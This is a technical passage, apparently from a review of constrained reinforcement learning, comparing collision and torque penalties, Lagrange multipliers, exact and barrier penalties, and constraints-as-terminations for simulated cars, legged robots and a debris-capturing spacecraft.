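The driving rewards contain a similar mistake. The car earns 1 for each good step and takes hundreds of good steps before it crashes, so a crash penalty of 10 is small compared with the total reward. The penalty looks severe only when compared with the reward for a single step. In the grid-world study, 83% of the experts made this kind of comparison, judging each situation separately without adding up the rewards.

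Knox and colleagues accept tuning by trial and error for a shaping reward that the designer keeps separate from the true one. They also accept changing the true reward if watching the car has changed the designer's mind about what good driving is. But changing it because the algorithm is learning poorly means changing the task to suit the algorithm.

### Reward functions from 2025 and 2026

Newer driving papers still use small collision penalties. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Distinguishing between victims improves on a flat penalty, which Abouelazm and colleagues criticise for treating a slow bump like a fast collision with a pedestrian. But if only these terms count and parking scores 0, driving breaks even with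 parking at one vehicle collision per 0.9 trip lengths, or one pedestrian or cyclist collision per 1.1. The car also earns reward for progress, which partly offsets the penalty for a crash halfway through a trip.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) train many simulated cars together. Each car earns 0.25 per waypoint and loses C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second with C = 1, a car loses 2 for a collision, which cancels the reward for eight waypoints. Counting only these terms, a car that crashes halfway along a route of more than 16 waypoints still scores higher than a parked one. If C is below 0.5, the collision doesn't end the drive.

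The researchers allow lenient penalties here because they want to fill the simulator with different kinds of drivers. They vary the weights and give the policy most of them as inputs. A low C therefore represents one reckless driver among many, and the low values are weak evidence of how the researchers would want a real car to drive. However, even the highest value of C is small.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A collision anywhere in a stretch replaces the whole score for that stretch, including any reward earned before the crash, with −5. The training algorithm also stops counting later reward. Within a single stretch, a crash therefore always scores below a parked car that has no penalties. Over a longer drive, the car keeps what it earned in earlier stretches, so one safe stretch worth 5 offsets a crash. If progress is worth at most 1 per step,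 a perfect stretch is worth about 27.5. The method also trains on recorded driving and applies separate penalties during training, so the −5 is not the only constraint on the car's behavior.

Some other reward terms change the parked car's score. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) penalises unnecessary idling, which makes parking less attractive and so weakens the deterrent against driving badly. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a small bonus for each step without a collision. This makes parking more attractive and strengthens the deterrent, because a parked car collects the bonus until time runs out, while a car that crashes stops collecting it. The bonus makes the parked-car test easier to pass, but a large one brings back the problem of a car that stays parked.

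Designers still choose collision weights by hand. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) describes its collision penalty as "heuristically chosen". *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains two baseline drivers with collision weights of 0.5 and 3.0.

These papers are too few to show what share of current rewards would fail. Where break-even crash rates can be calculated, they are still far above the crash rates of human drivers. However, some researchers no longer rely on the penalty alone. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that adding risk measures to the reward improves safety only to some extent, and that safety still deteriorates in complicated traffic. They train a separate network to estimate each action's future collision risk. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the algorithm adjusts the action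 step by step until the estimate falls below the threshold or the algorithm reaches its adjustment limit. They report fewer collisions than with the comparison methods, but only in simulation.

Checking driving rewards remains mostly manual. Abouelazm and colleagues looked for a general validation method and found only the checks by Knox and colleagues, some of which they consider impractical to carry out by hand in complex traffic. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric that compares a reward function with a person's stated preferences, and warns that the metric can mislead if those preferences don't reflect what the person believes. For a self-driving car, the person would also have to compare risks. Setting the collision penalty requires judging how many safe trips would justify one crash, which is harder than judging that a parked car is better than a crash.

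## Torque limits on simulated walkers and the choice of penalty weight

A torque limit is easier to state than the value of a crash, because the designer can start from the motor's data sheet and doesn't have to decide how many safe trips make up for one collision. They still have to find a penalty weight that makes the controller both keep to the limit and do its job.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested this on six simulated robots that earn reward mainly for moving forward. The researchers wanted the average torque to stay below 25% to prolong the motors' life. They subtracted λ times the torque from the reward at every step. They trained each robot with λ fixed at 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, and also with a method that adjusts λ during training. Each cell of the table below gives the average torque, then the reward.

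| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 37.4%, 65 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 28.4%, 3,199 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 31.4%, 1,768 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.1%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
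| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 40.8%, 2,462 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 35.9%, 1,234 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

None of the four fixed penalty weights kept all six robots within the torque limit. With λ = 0.1, the ant met the limit and kept 77% of its unpenalised reward. The half-cheetah also met it but made no progress, while the swimmer and the humanoid still exceeded it. The walker met the limit even without a penalty.

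Some of these differences are noise. A larger λ penalizes torque more heavily, so it should never raise the torque of a fully trained policy, yet the swimmer's torque rose from 30.4% to 37.4% when λ went from 0 to 0.00001. Gaps of a few percentage points in the table therefore mean little. The half-cheetah's drop from 2,990 to −0.4 is far too large to be noise.

Tessler and colleagues explain the pattern by the size of the rewards. A robot that can earn a lot needs a heavy penalty before torque noticeably affects its total reward, and the same penalty can outweigh the reward of a robot that earns little. The balance also shifts during training, because an untrained robot earns little. If the weight is large, the robot may learn to hold still and may never unlearn it.

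A penalty weight that works in one implementation may not work in another, even for the same robot. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to reproduce the half-cheetah results with nearly the same settings. With a weight of 1, the reproduced robot still walked, with a reward of about 1,500 and an average torque of 39%, whereas a weight of 0.1 had stopped it in the original experiment. At weights of 10 and 100, the reproduced robot applied no torque. The difference may be due to some detail of the implementation. The post suggests that its training algorithm, which restricts how far the policy can change in one update, weakened the penalty, but Tessler and colleagues used the same algorithm.

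### Adjusting the weight during training

In the last column of the table, λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that the training algorithm raises or lowers until the limit holds. The algorithm runs the current policy, records its rewards and torque, and improves the policy on the reward minus λ times the torque. It then updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average cost, d is the budget and η is a small step size. If the limit is 25% and the torque averages 37%, λ rises by 0.12η. If the torque averages 20%, λ falls by 0.05η. The weight λ settles only when the average torque equals the limit, or when λ has fallen to zero and the robot stays within the limit without a penalty.

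With this method, all six robots ended below the torque limit or within 1.7 percentage points of it. The gain over a fixed weight was large for the half-cheetah, with a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, and negligible for the ant. The walker's reward was only 592, compared with 3,364 with no penalty, at about the same torque. Tessler and colleagues concede that the walker is an exception and that the hopper's result is unclear. Their experiments are good evidence that adjusting the weight can keep different robots' torque near or below the limit, but weaker evidence that it produces the best way of walking at that limit.

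They also prove that the method converges to a policy that meets the limit, under some conditions. The main one is that any policy that breaks the limit can be brought closer to it by some small change. Torque limits plausibly satisfy this, because a robot can always use less torque, down to none. The proof doesn't cover the policies used before convergence. λ starts at zero in these experiments, so the robots can exceed the torque limit early in training without penalty, which is harmless only because the motors are simulated.

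The weight also tends to overshoot. λ keeps rising as long as the torque is above the limit, even while the policy is responding to the last increase. By the time the torque has come down to 25%, λ is higher than it needs to be, and the torque keeps falling. λ then shrinks, but the robot may have become far too cautious by the time λ returns to a suitable value. The same overshoot then happens in the other direction. *CSPO* describes this lag as a well-known weakness of multiplier methods. Tessler and colleagues damp the swings by changing λ much more slowly than the policy and shrinking η during training.

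### When no fixed weight works

Suppose a machine has two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 at no cost, action B gives a reward of 3 at a cost of 1, and the average cost may be at most 0.25. The best policy uses B a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 per step.

With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, B earns 3 − λ. If λ is below 2, the machine always uses B and incurs four times the permitted cost. If λ is above 2, it always uses A and earns 1, a third less than it could earn within the limit. At exactly 2, the two actions earn the same, as the pump's policies did at a weight of 0.5.

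A multiplier gets closer, but in an odd way. Let η = 0.3, and suppose the policy responds to each new λ at once. While the machine uses B, λ rises by 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 per update, and while it uses A, λ falls by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Starting from zero, λ passes 2 at the ninth update. From then on it repeats a cycle of four:

| λ | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.950 | B | 1 |
| 2.175 | A | 0 |
| 2.100 | A | 0 |
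| 2.025 | A | 0 |

Over the cycle the machine uses B exactly a quarter of the time and earns 1.5 on average, as it should. But each policy in the cycle always uses A or always uses B, so a designer who stops training and installs the latest policy does not get this mix.

Some proofs about multiplier methods cover only the average violation over all of training. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, object that caution at one stage of training can then offset violations at another. They add that a designer can't recover the average policy by averaging the neural networks' parameters, because the result generally has no clear meaning.

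Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) use a simple example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* to show that some constrained problems have a best policy that no weighted sum of the rewards produces, so neither a fixed weight nor an ordinary multiplier method will find it. Their remedy is to make the multiplier λ one of the policy's inputs. The machine learns during training what to do at each value of λ, and they keep updating λ by the same rule after training ends. They prove that the actions then come from the optimal policy.

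In the two-action example, the finished machine would use B below 2 and A above it, and would run through the table above for as long as it operates. To do this, it must keep measuring the cost. A robot with a torque limit can probably do that, but a machine whose cost was available only in the simulator could not.

### Penalising only the excess

The fixed weight failed in the two-action example because it applied to every unit of cost, including the units that the budget allows. A fixed weight can work if the designer penalises only the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget.

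The kinked and squared penalties from the pump example both work this way. Let q be the share of steps on which the machine uses B. The reward per step is then 1 + 2q and the average cost is q. The kinked one, an *exact* penalty, subtracts a multiple β of the excess:

1 + 2q − β max(0, q − 0.25)

For any β above 2, the best q is exactly 0.25. With a quadratic penalty (β times the square of the excess), the best q is 0.25 + 1/β, as long as β is large enough to keep this below 1.

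A penalty can also begin before the machine reaches the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as the average cost approaches the budget from below. In this example the barrier adds log(0.25 − q)/τ to the reward, where the constant τ sets its strength, and the best q is 0.25 − 1/(2τ). Yang and colleagues prove that for a single limit such a barrier reduces performance by at most 1/τ, apart from a term for an exploration bonus that they also add.

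| Penalty | Share of B | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| λ below 2 on all cost | 100% | 3.0 |
| λ above 2 on all cost | 0% | 1.0 |
| Exact, β = 10 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Quadratic, β = 10 | 35% | 1.7 |
| Barrier, τ = 10 | 20% | 1.4 |

This example supports using the exact penalty, but it leaves out the noise of real training. According to *CSPO*, exact penalties need large weights, which can amplify errors in the algorithm's estimate of which way to change the policy.

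All these penalties also lose some of the simplicity that makes penalties popular, because they depend on the average cost over many steps. The algorithm has to estimate that average before it can work out how much to subtract from each step's reward. With the quadratic penalty, it subtracts 2β times the current excess for each unit of cost. At β = 10 and q = 0.35 this comes to 2, the weight at which the two actions tie. The amount subtracted per unit of cost therefore changes during training even though β is fixed. It depends on the current excess, whereas a multiplier adds up past excesses.

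That may be why a quadratic penalty was much steadier than a multiplier in tests by Wolf and colleagues. The agent had to visit as wide a range of states as possible while staying within a safety limit. In a small grid world, 97.2% of the policies from the last 1,000 rounds of training with the penalty were within 0.1 of meeting the limit, compared with 65.3% for a multiplier method that they had tuned for the comparison. When a simulated cart had to swing up a pole without leaving its stretch of track, the figures were 96.9% and 70.0%.

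The penalty weight β needed little tuning. Raising it from 1 to 100 in the grid world doubled the training time, from about 5,000 rounds to 10,000, but hardly changed the final policy. These experiments test exploration with no task reward and include only one competing method, so they don't show how a walking robot would perform.

*CSPO* combines the two approaches. It keeps a multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty that acts only while the policy is over budget. It also makes smaller corrections where a small change in the policy has a large effect on the cost. The researchers compared it with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost budget of 25. On a hopping robot, it achieved a return of 1,692 at a cost of 7, while a standard multiplier method achieved 607 at a cost of 23. It had the best return within the budget on all four navigation tasks.

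*CSPO* did not do best on every task. On the half-cheetah it returned 2,008, while FOCOPS returned 2,871 and also kept to the budget. Another method reduces the swings by adjusting λ with a feedback controller of the kind used to regulate temperature. It returned 2,798 on the half-cheetah, but only 6.4 on a navigation task where *CSPO* returned 23.8. The best method seems to depend on the machine, much as the best weight did for Tessler and colleagues.

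### The Minmax penalty

Sometimes the designer doesn't want to trade reward against violations at all, and only needs a penalty that is certain to be large enough. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for one. It applies to tasks without discounting in which entering an unsafe state ends the run:

Minmax penalty = min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D is the *diameter*, the longest time that any policy takes to end a run, on average, from the worst starting state. C is the *controllability*, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. (The definition has to leave out pairs of equally safe policies, or C would be zero wherever two safe routes exist.)

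A policy that takes a risk can gain at most about (R_max − R_min) × D in other rewards, because no run lasts longer than D on average. It also raises the chance of an unsafe ending by at least C. If the penalty equals the largest possible gain divided by C, the expected loss from the added risk is therefore at least as large as that gain. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any larger penalty, the best policy minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending, whatever the other rewards are.

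They illustrate this with a robot that loses 1 per step. One action leads towards a goal two steps away, and the other leads to an unsafe state one step away. With probability p, each action has the other's effect, and the robot fails to complete the last step to the goal. If p = 0, the robot loses 2 on the safe route, so it must lose more than 2 for entering the unsafe state. This matches the formula, where D = 2 and C = 1 give a penalty of −2. For p below a half, D stays at 2 and C is 1 − 2p, so the penalty is −4 at p = 0.25 and −10 at p = 0.4. The penalty has to be larger when the robot has less control over where it ends up.

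The first version of the paper, from May 2023, also states that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe. This can't be true in general. In the same example with p = 0.25, the safe action becomes better once the penalty for the unsafe state exceeds 2.33, well below 4. So the formula gives a penalty that is large enough, but not always the smallest that works. This matters because larger penalties slowed learning in the paper's experiments.

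Computing D and C for a real machine would mean examining every possible policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead use the gap between the highest and lowest returns that the learner currently predicts, and update the penalty as those predictions change. A simulated robot trained this way hit obstacles far less often than robots trained with three other methods, including a multiplier method with a budget of zero, but it earned less reward. When they changed the task so that hitting an obstacle no longer ended the run, a robot trained with their method struggled to combine reward with safety. Torque limits resemble this changed task, because a robot that strains its motors usually keeps walking.

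### Whether to state a limit or a penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue for using their penalty instead of constraints. A designer who sets a budget, they say, has to write a cost function as well as a reward, which can be just as hard, and the budgets in common use still allow frequent violations. Two years later, Ramirez and colleagues argued for constraints, because a penalty weight does not set a limit that anyone can check the finished controller against.

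The torque experiments favour Ramirez and colleagues. Tessler and colleagues set the same 25% torque limit for all six robots, but no single penalty weight corresponded to that limit on all of them. However, a designer using a fixed weight can also measure the torque, compare it with 25% and train again with a different weight. This amounts to adjusting a multiplier by hand, with a full training run for every update.

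Multipliers don't remove tuning either. In an attempted reproduction described in ICLR Blogposts, the method worked only when the multiplier λ changed faster than the policy, which contradicts an assumption of the original proof. Wolf and colleagues' results are the best evidence here for a fixed weight, but their penalty applies only to the excess over a stated budget. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. The quantity being penalized seems to matter more than whether the weight stays fixed.

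### What a budget on average cost permits

A robot that applies full torque a quarter of the time and none otherwise has the same average torque as one that applies 25% of full torque throughout. But the heat in a motor's windings grows roughly with the square of the torque, so the first robot's motors produce about four times as much heat, and a single burst at full torque might strip a gear.

An average over runs can hide worse. Suppose a controller incurs a cost of 100 in one run out of 400 and none in the others. Its average cost is 0.25. Whether it is acceptable depends on how the designer words the limit:

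| Limit | This controller | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| At most 1% of runs cost more than 25 | 0.25% | Yes |
| The worst 1% of runs cost at most 10 on average | 25 | No |
| No run costs more than 25 | 100 | No |

The second is a *chance constraint*, which limits how often violations happen but not how severe they are. The third limits the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of runs, so it accounts for severity.

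A controller usually needs to track its accumulated cost to keep within limits of this kind, because two robots in the same position should act differently if one has nearly reached its cost limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) therefore adds the accumulated cost to the policy's inputs and subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy violates the constraint. The method handles average, chance and CVaR limits.

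The strictest version makes the reward minus infinity as soon as the budget runs out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) attributes this to Sootla and colleagues, who wanted a controller that almost surely never exceeds its budget. But if every policy has some chance of exceeding it, they all have an expected return of minus infinity, so a policy that rarely exceeds the budget scores no better than one that often does. The Minmax penalty avoids this because it is finite.

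The penalty in the 2026 paper is also finite. At each step, the method subtracts the change in a potential that depends on the accumulated cost. As in the shaping theorem, all the terms cancel except the first and last, but this method uses the last term to penalize the controller based on its total accumulated cost.

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) compared two limits on a simulated car trained to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per run. One limit applied to the average cost and the other to the average *excess* over the budget. A run with a cost of 40 has an excess of 15, and a run with a cost of 10 has an excess of zero, so runs under budget can't offset runs over it.

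| | Limit on average cost | Limit on average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 24.4 | 11.0 |
| Runs over budget | 36.4% | 9.4% |
| Average cost of those runs | 46.0 | 31.4 |
| Return | 34.0 | 33.3 |

The first car met its limit of 25 on average but exceeded it in more than a third of its runs, and those runs averaged nearly twice the limit. Limiting the excess reduced it from an average of about 7.6 per run to 0.6 and lowered the car's return by only 2%. The loss of return looks larger in comparison with a simpler multiplier method, which returned 36.7 but exceeded the limit in 29.2% of runs.

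Moghimi and Ávila Pires reduced violations further by training a separate car for this one budget. That car exceeded the budget of 25 in only 0.7% of runs, with a return of 30.1. When it went over, its cost averaged 33.3, slightly more than the 31.4 of the car trained for a range of budgets. That may be tolerable for wear that builds up slowly. If a single violation can break the machine, 0.7% of runs is still too many, and the designer needs something outside the reward that blocks the command.

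## Walking robots whose rewards stop when a limit is broken

A designer can deter violations without subtracting from the reward by ending a training run when the controller breaks a limit, so that it loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. In *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains animated characters, a character whose torso or head touches the ground earns nothing for the rest of the run. This discourages falling and keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

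Stopping all future reward whenever a limit is broken works badly for a robot with dozens of limits, because an untrained robot is nearly always breaking at least one of them. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a softer version, Constraints as Terminations, in which a larger violation removes a larger share of the future reward.

### From a violation to a lost reward

For each limit i, let cᵢ be the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit, or zero if it stays within it. The method turns these amounts into a single probability, δ, of losing the reward from this step onwards:

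δ = the largest, over all limits, of pᵢ × min(1, cᵢ/mᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the highest probability that limit i can produce, and mᵢ is a running scale, a moving average of the largest violation of that limit in each batch of training data. The training objective becomes

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δₜ) r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Suppose a motor has a torque limit of 3 newton metres, the running scale is 2 and p is 0.25. A torque of 4 exceeds the limit by 1, which is half the scale, so δ is half of p, or 0.125. The robot loses an eighth of its reward for that step and for every later one.

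After a violation, the algorithm gives later rewards less weight but continues the simulated run, so the robot can still learn how to get back within the limit. The running scale makes limits in different units comparable, and it shrinks as the robot improves, which keeps small violations from becoming negligible. Because the formula takes the largest value, breaking three limits at once reduces the weight no more than breaking the worst of them alone.

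For the pump, setting δ to 0.05 on every step above the pressure limit has almost the same effect as adding the 5% chance of a burst to the simulator, so safe running again scores far higher. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change which policy is better, because a termination removes a fraction of the return. A fixed penalty weight lacks this property, which is partly why no single weight suited all six of Tessler and colleagues' robots.

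However, δ does not estimate damage. Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for hard footfalls and for collisions of the robot's knees or body. For the other limits, including torque, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore early. A policy can still break these softer limits if the expected gain in reward exceeds the expected loss.

### Tests in simulation and on a real robot

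Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 limit terms. They first compared four methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each.

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, a penalty-based method | 593 | 8% |
| Graded terminations with p = 1 for every limit | 0 | – |
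| Full termination for any violation | 0 | – |

The robots in the last two rows never learned to walk. The comparison with N-P3O is less clear because the researchers used their own reproduction of it, which learned only after they turned two of the gait limits into rewards.

They then ran the policies on the real robot, using motion-capture cameras to supply the shape of the ground. The robot crossed stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body in 79.4% of attempts, and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When the researchers also expressed the task, following a commanded velocity, as a limit, it succeeded in 90.6% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

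Most of that gain came from climbing the stairs sideways, where success rose from 42.5% to 85%. The first version often stayed off the stairs because a robot that stands still, like the parked car, loses some reward but avoids the risk of a violation. Treating the commanded velocity as a limit makes standing still a violation too.

These trials are good evidence that terminations can keep a real robot's torque within bounds. They don't show that penalties would have done worse, because no penalty-based method ran on the real robot.

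### When a violation shrinks the other penalties

Robot rewards often include penalties for things other than broken limits, such as using a lot of power or moving jerkily. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a termination multiplies these penalties by 1 − δ as well. A robot that breaks a limit therefore receives a smaller penalty for the power it uses.

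In an example with made-up numbers, two steps each earn a task reward of 0.2, but the one that breaks a limit uses three times as much power.

| | Safe step | Violating step |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| δ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Score with power as a penalty | 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 | 0.1 × (0.2 − 3.0) = −0.28 |
| Score with the reward exp(−power) | 0.2 + 0.37 = 0.57 | 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.025 |

Without termination, the violating step would have scored −2.8. Termination removed nine tenths of that, making the violating step score higher than the safe one. Violations and large power penalties are likely to occur together because mechanical power is torque times speed, so a robot that exceeds its torque or speed limit tends to use a lot of power. For a hard limit, δ is 1 and the power penalty disappears.

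Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore require every reward term to be zero or more, so a violation can only reduce the return. They replace the power penalty with a reward that is highest at zero power and falls towards zero as power rises, like the exponential in the last row.

The table leaves out the future reward that the robot also loses. If V is the return it can expect from the next step onwards, a step is worth

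(1 − δ)(r + γV)

A higher δ lowers this value when r + γV is positive and raises it when r + γV is negative. With γ = 0.99 and power as a penalty, the safe step has a value of −0.8 + 0.99V and the violating step has a value of −0.28 + 0.099V. The safe step is better when V is above about 0.58, so a robot with a V above that will keep to the limit despite the fault.

If every later step also scores −0.8, V is −80. The safe step is worth −80 and the violating step about −8, so the robot does better by breaking the limit, which removes most of its negative future reward. With the exponential reward, V is about 57, so the safe step is worth about 57 and the violating step less than 6. The fault therefore matters most when the penalties outweigh the task reward, which seems most likely early in training, before the robot has learned to do the task.

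### Ending a run to escape a negative reward

The same incentive exists without any limits, for example when a controller is penalized on every step and can escape the penalty by crashing early. Researchers have studied this in imitation learning, where the algorithm infers a reward from demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes one in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the run. Every step earns 1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that gives every state a negative reward and counts the end of a run as zero learns to stop early in both versions, although stopping early is correct only when each step earns −1.

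Rewards that are always positive can discourage an agent from completing its task, because completing it ends the run and stops the rewards. In experiments in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with only positive rewards always continued until the time limit and never learned the task. Agents with negative rewards ended their runs sooner, but in a task with several possible endings they succeeded less often than agents whose reward was designed to favor neither longer nor shorter runs.

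Non-negative rewards are therefore risky for a task that ends on success. The lunar task avoids this risk because every run lasts ten seconds, but a robot that stood still could collect nearly a quarter of the maximum reward. By the weights in the paper, perfect tracking earns 5 per second, while low power, smooth movement and stability together earn up to 1.55.

The simplest way to make rewards non-negative is to add a constant. Adding 3 to each score before the termination applies gives the safe step a score of 2.2 and the violating step 0.02. Chane-Sane and colleagues had already assumed non-negative rewards in 2024, and noted that this loses no generality if the reward has a lower bound. The 2026 paper adds an explanation of what goes wrong when a designer ignores the assumption.

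Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, in this kind of training, adding a constant has the same effect as adding a bonus for keeping the reward running. A larger constant makes the policy keep to its limits more strictly but perform the task less well. They show that the constant plays the same role as a Lagrange multiplier, so a designer who adds one is still choosing a weight.

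The exponential reward is nearly flat at high power. Going from 3 to 4 loses 1 under the penalty but only about 0.03 under the exponential. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the power by half its nominal peak, which is 450 watts for the legs. The rule prevents a violation from raising the return, but the termination still weakens other incentives during one, including the incentive to save power. Cutting power from 3 to 1 normally gains 0.32, but at δ = 0.9 it gains only 0.03.

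### The simulated lunar robot

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues applied the rule to a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, with an arm on its back. The robot had to walk across rough ground under lunar gravity and bring its gripper to a given position and angle. All the tests were simulated. On easy terrain, the gripper was off by an average of 3.2 centimetres and 6.8 degrees. On crater slopes of 30 degrees, the position error rose to about 13 centimetres.

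To see what the limits contributed, the researchers trained three more policies, each without some of the soft limits (those with p below 1). The table gives the percentage of time spent over each limit in 5,000 runs on easy terrain.

| Limit | All limits | No soft limits | No body-speed limit | No posture limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 13.92 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 4.89 | 0 | 0 |
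| Body speed | 11.58 | 22.66 | 21.79 | 12.78 |
| Leg posture | 6.45 | 38.60 | 7.94 | 52.91 |
| Foot slip | 2.52 | 4.27 | 2.53 | 2.75 |

Under the policy with all the limits, the robot never fell, struck anything with a part other than its feet, or exceeded the limit on foot impact. But it exceeded the body-speed limit of 0.25 metres per second more than a tenth of the time. The researchers explain that the robot would have to walk at the limit for the full ten seconds to cover 2.5 metres, the greatest forward distance to a target. It also earns tracking reward for as long as the gripper is in place, so it earns more reward by arriving early.

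The ablations are good evidence that the limits change the robot's behaviour, and that removing a limit mostly affects the quantity it governed. But they don't test the rule that rewards should be non-negative, because all four policies used the same non-negative rewards and nobody trained a version with power as a penalty. The argument for the rule therefore rests on the algebra. The new policy tracks more accurately than the one in the team's earlier study, *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but this isn't clear evidence for the rule either, because the researchers changed the rewards, the limits and the terrain together.

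Another experiment suggests that a penalty can work under terminations. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) also trained a Go2 with Constraints as Terminations, but rewarded it for following a commanded velocity and subtracted a penalty for power. In simulation, the policy broke its most frequently exceeded limit on 0.50% of steps, compared with 0.86% for a version without the power penalty. The fault would have pushed this difference the other way. The policy also worked on a real Go2 without further training.

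A likely explanation, based on the formula for the value of a step, is that a robot that walks well earns enough reward for its velocity to keep r + γV positive. Kordos and colleagues also raised the weight on power gradually over the first 12,000 rounds of training, so that the robot could learn to walk before the penalty became large.

They also compared terminations with penalties for the limits themselves, keeping the power penalty in every version:

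| Treatment of the limits | Steps over the limit | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Terminations | 0.50% | 0.28 |
| Penalty with a weight of 10 | 1.9% | 0.34 |
| None | 53.4% | 1.53 |

Cost of transport is the energy used, divided by the robot's weight and the distance it covers. Kordos and colleagues conclude that simple penalties are not sufficient. The result favours terminations, but the penalties were at a disadvantage because they used one weight for every limit, even though the excesses were in different units. The terminations used a separate scale for each limit. The researchers tried only three weights, and only one produced a stable trot.

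### One scale for two phases

The running scale can also weaken a limit. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a simulated spacecraft that had to approach a piece of tumbling debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. The spacecraft's body should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second while gripping, but it has to move at about 0.1 metres per second during the approach.

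If the limit of 0.01 applies throughout, the approach exceeds it by 0.09, and the running scale settles near 0.09. A drift that exceeds the limit by 0.01 during the grip is then about a ninth of the scale. With p = 0.25, δ is about 0.03, so the limit has little effect during the grip, where it is needed.

The researchers split the limit into a loose one of 0.08, which applies all the time, and a tight one of 0.01, which applies only while the arms touch the debris. Each has its own scale, so the same drift during the grip now gives a δ of about 0.5. The separate scale raises δ ninefold, and the rest of the increase comes from doubling p to 0.5 for the tight limit.

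The limit on the debris's rotation speed follows the same idea. It begins at contact, because a limit that applied from the start would take away reward during the approach, when the spacecraft can't yet affect the rotation.

The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials with the split limits, but in only 23.8% with a single limit that switched from the loose value to the tight one at contact. With the single limit, it still gripped the debris in every trial but usually failed to bring it fully to rest. This is strong evidence for splitting the limits in this task, but weaker evidence for the explanation. The single limit was already loose during the approach, so the approach should have inflated its scale much less than in the calculation.

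## Contact-force sensors, insulin pumps and penalties on the wrong measurement

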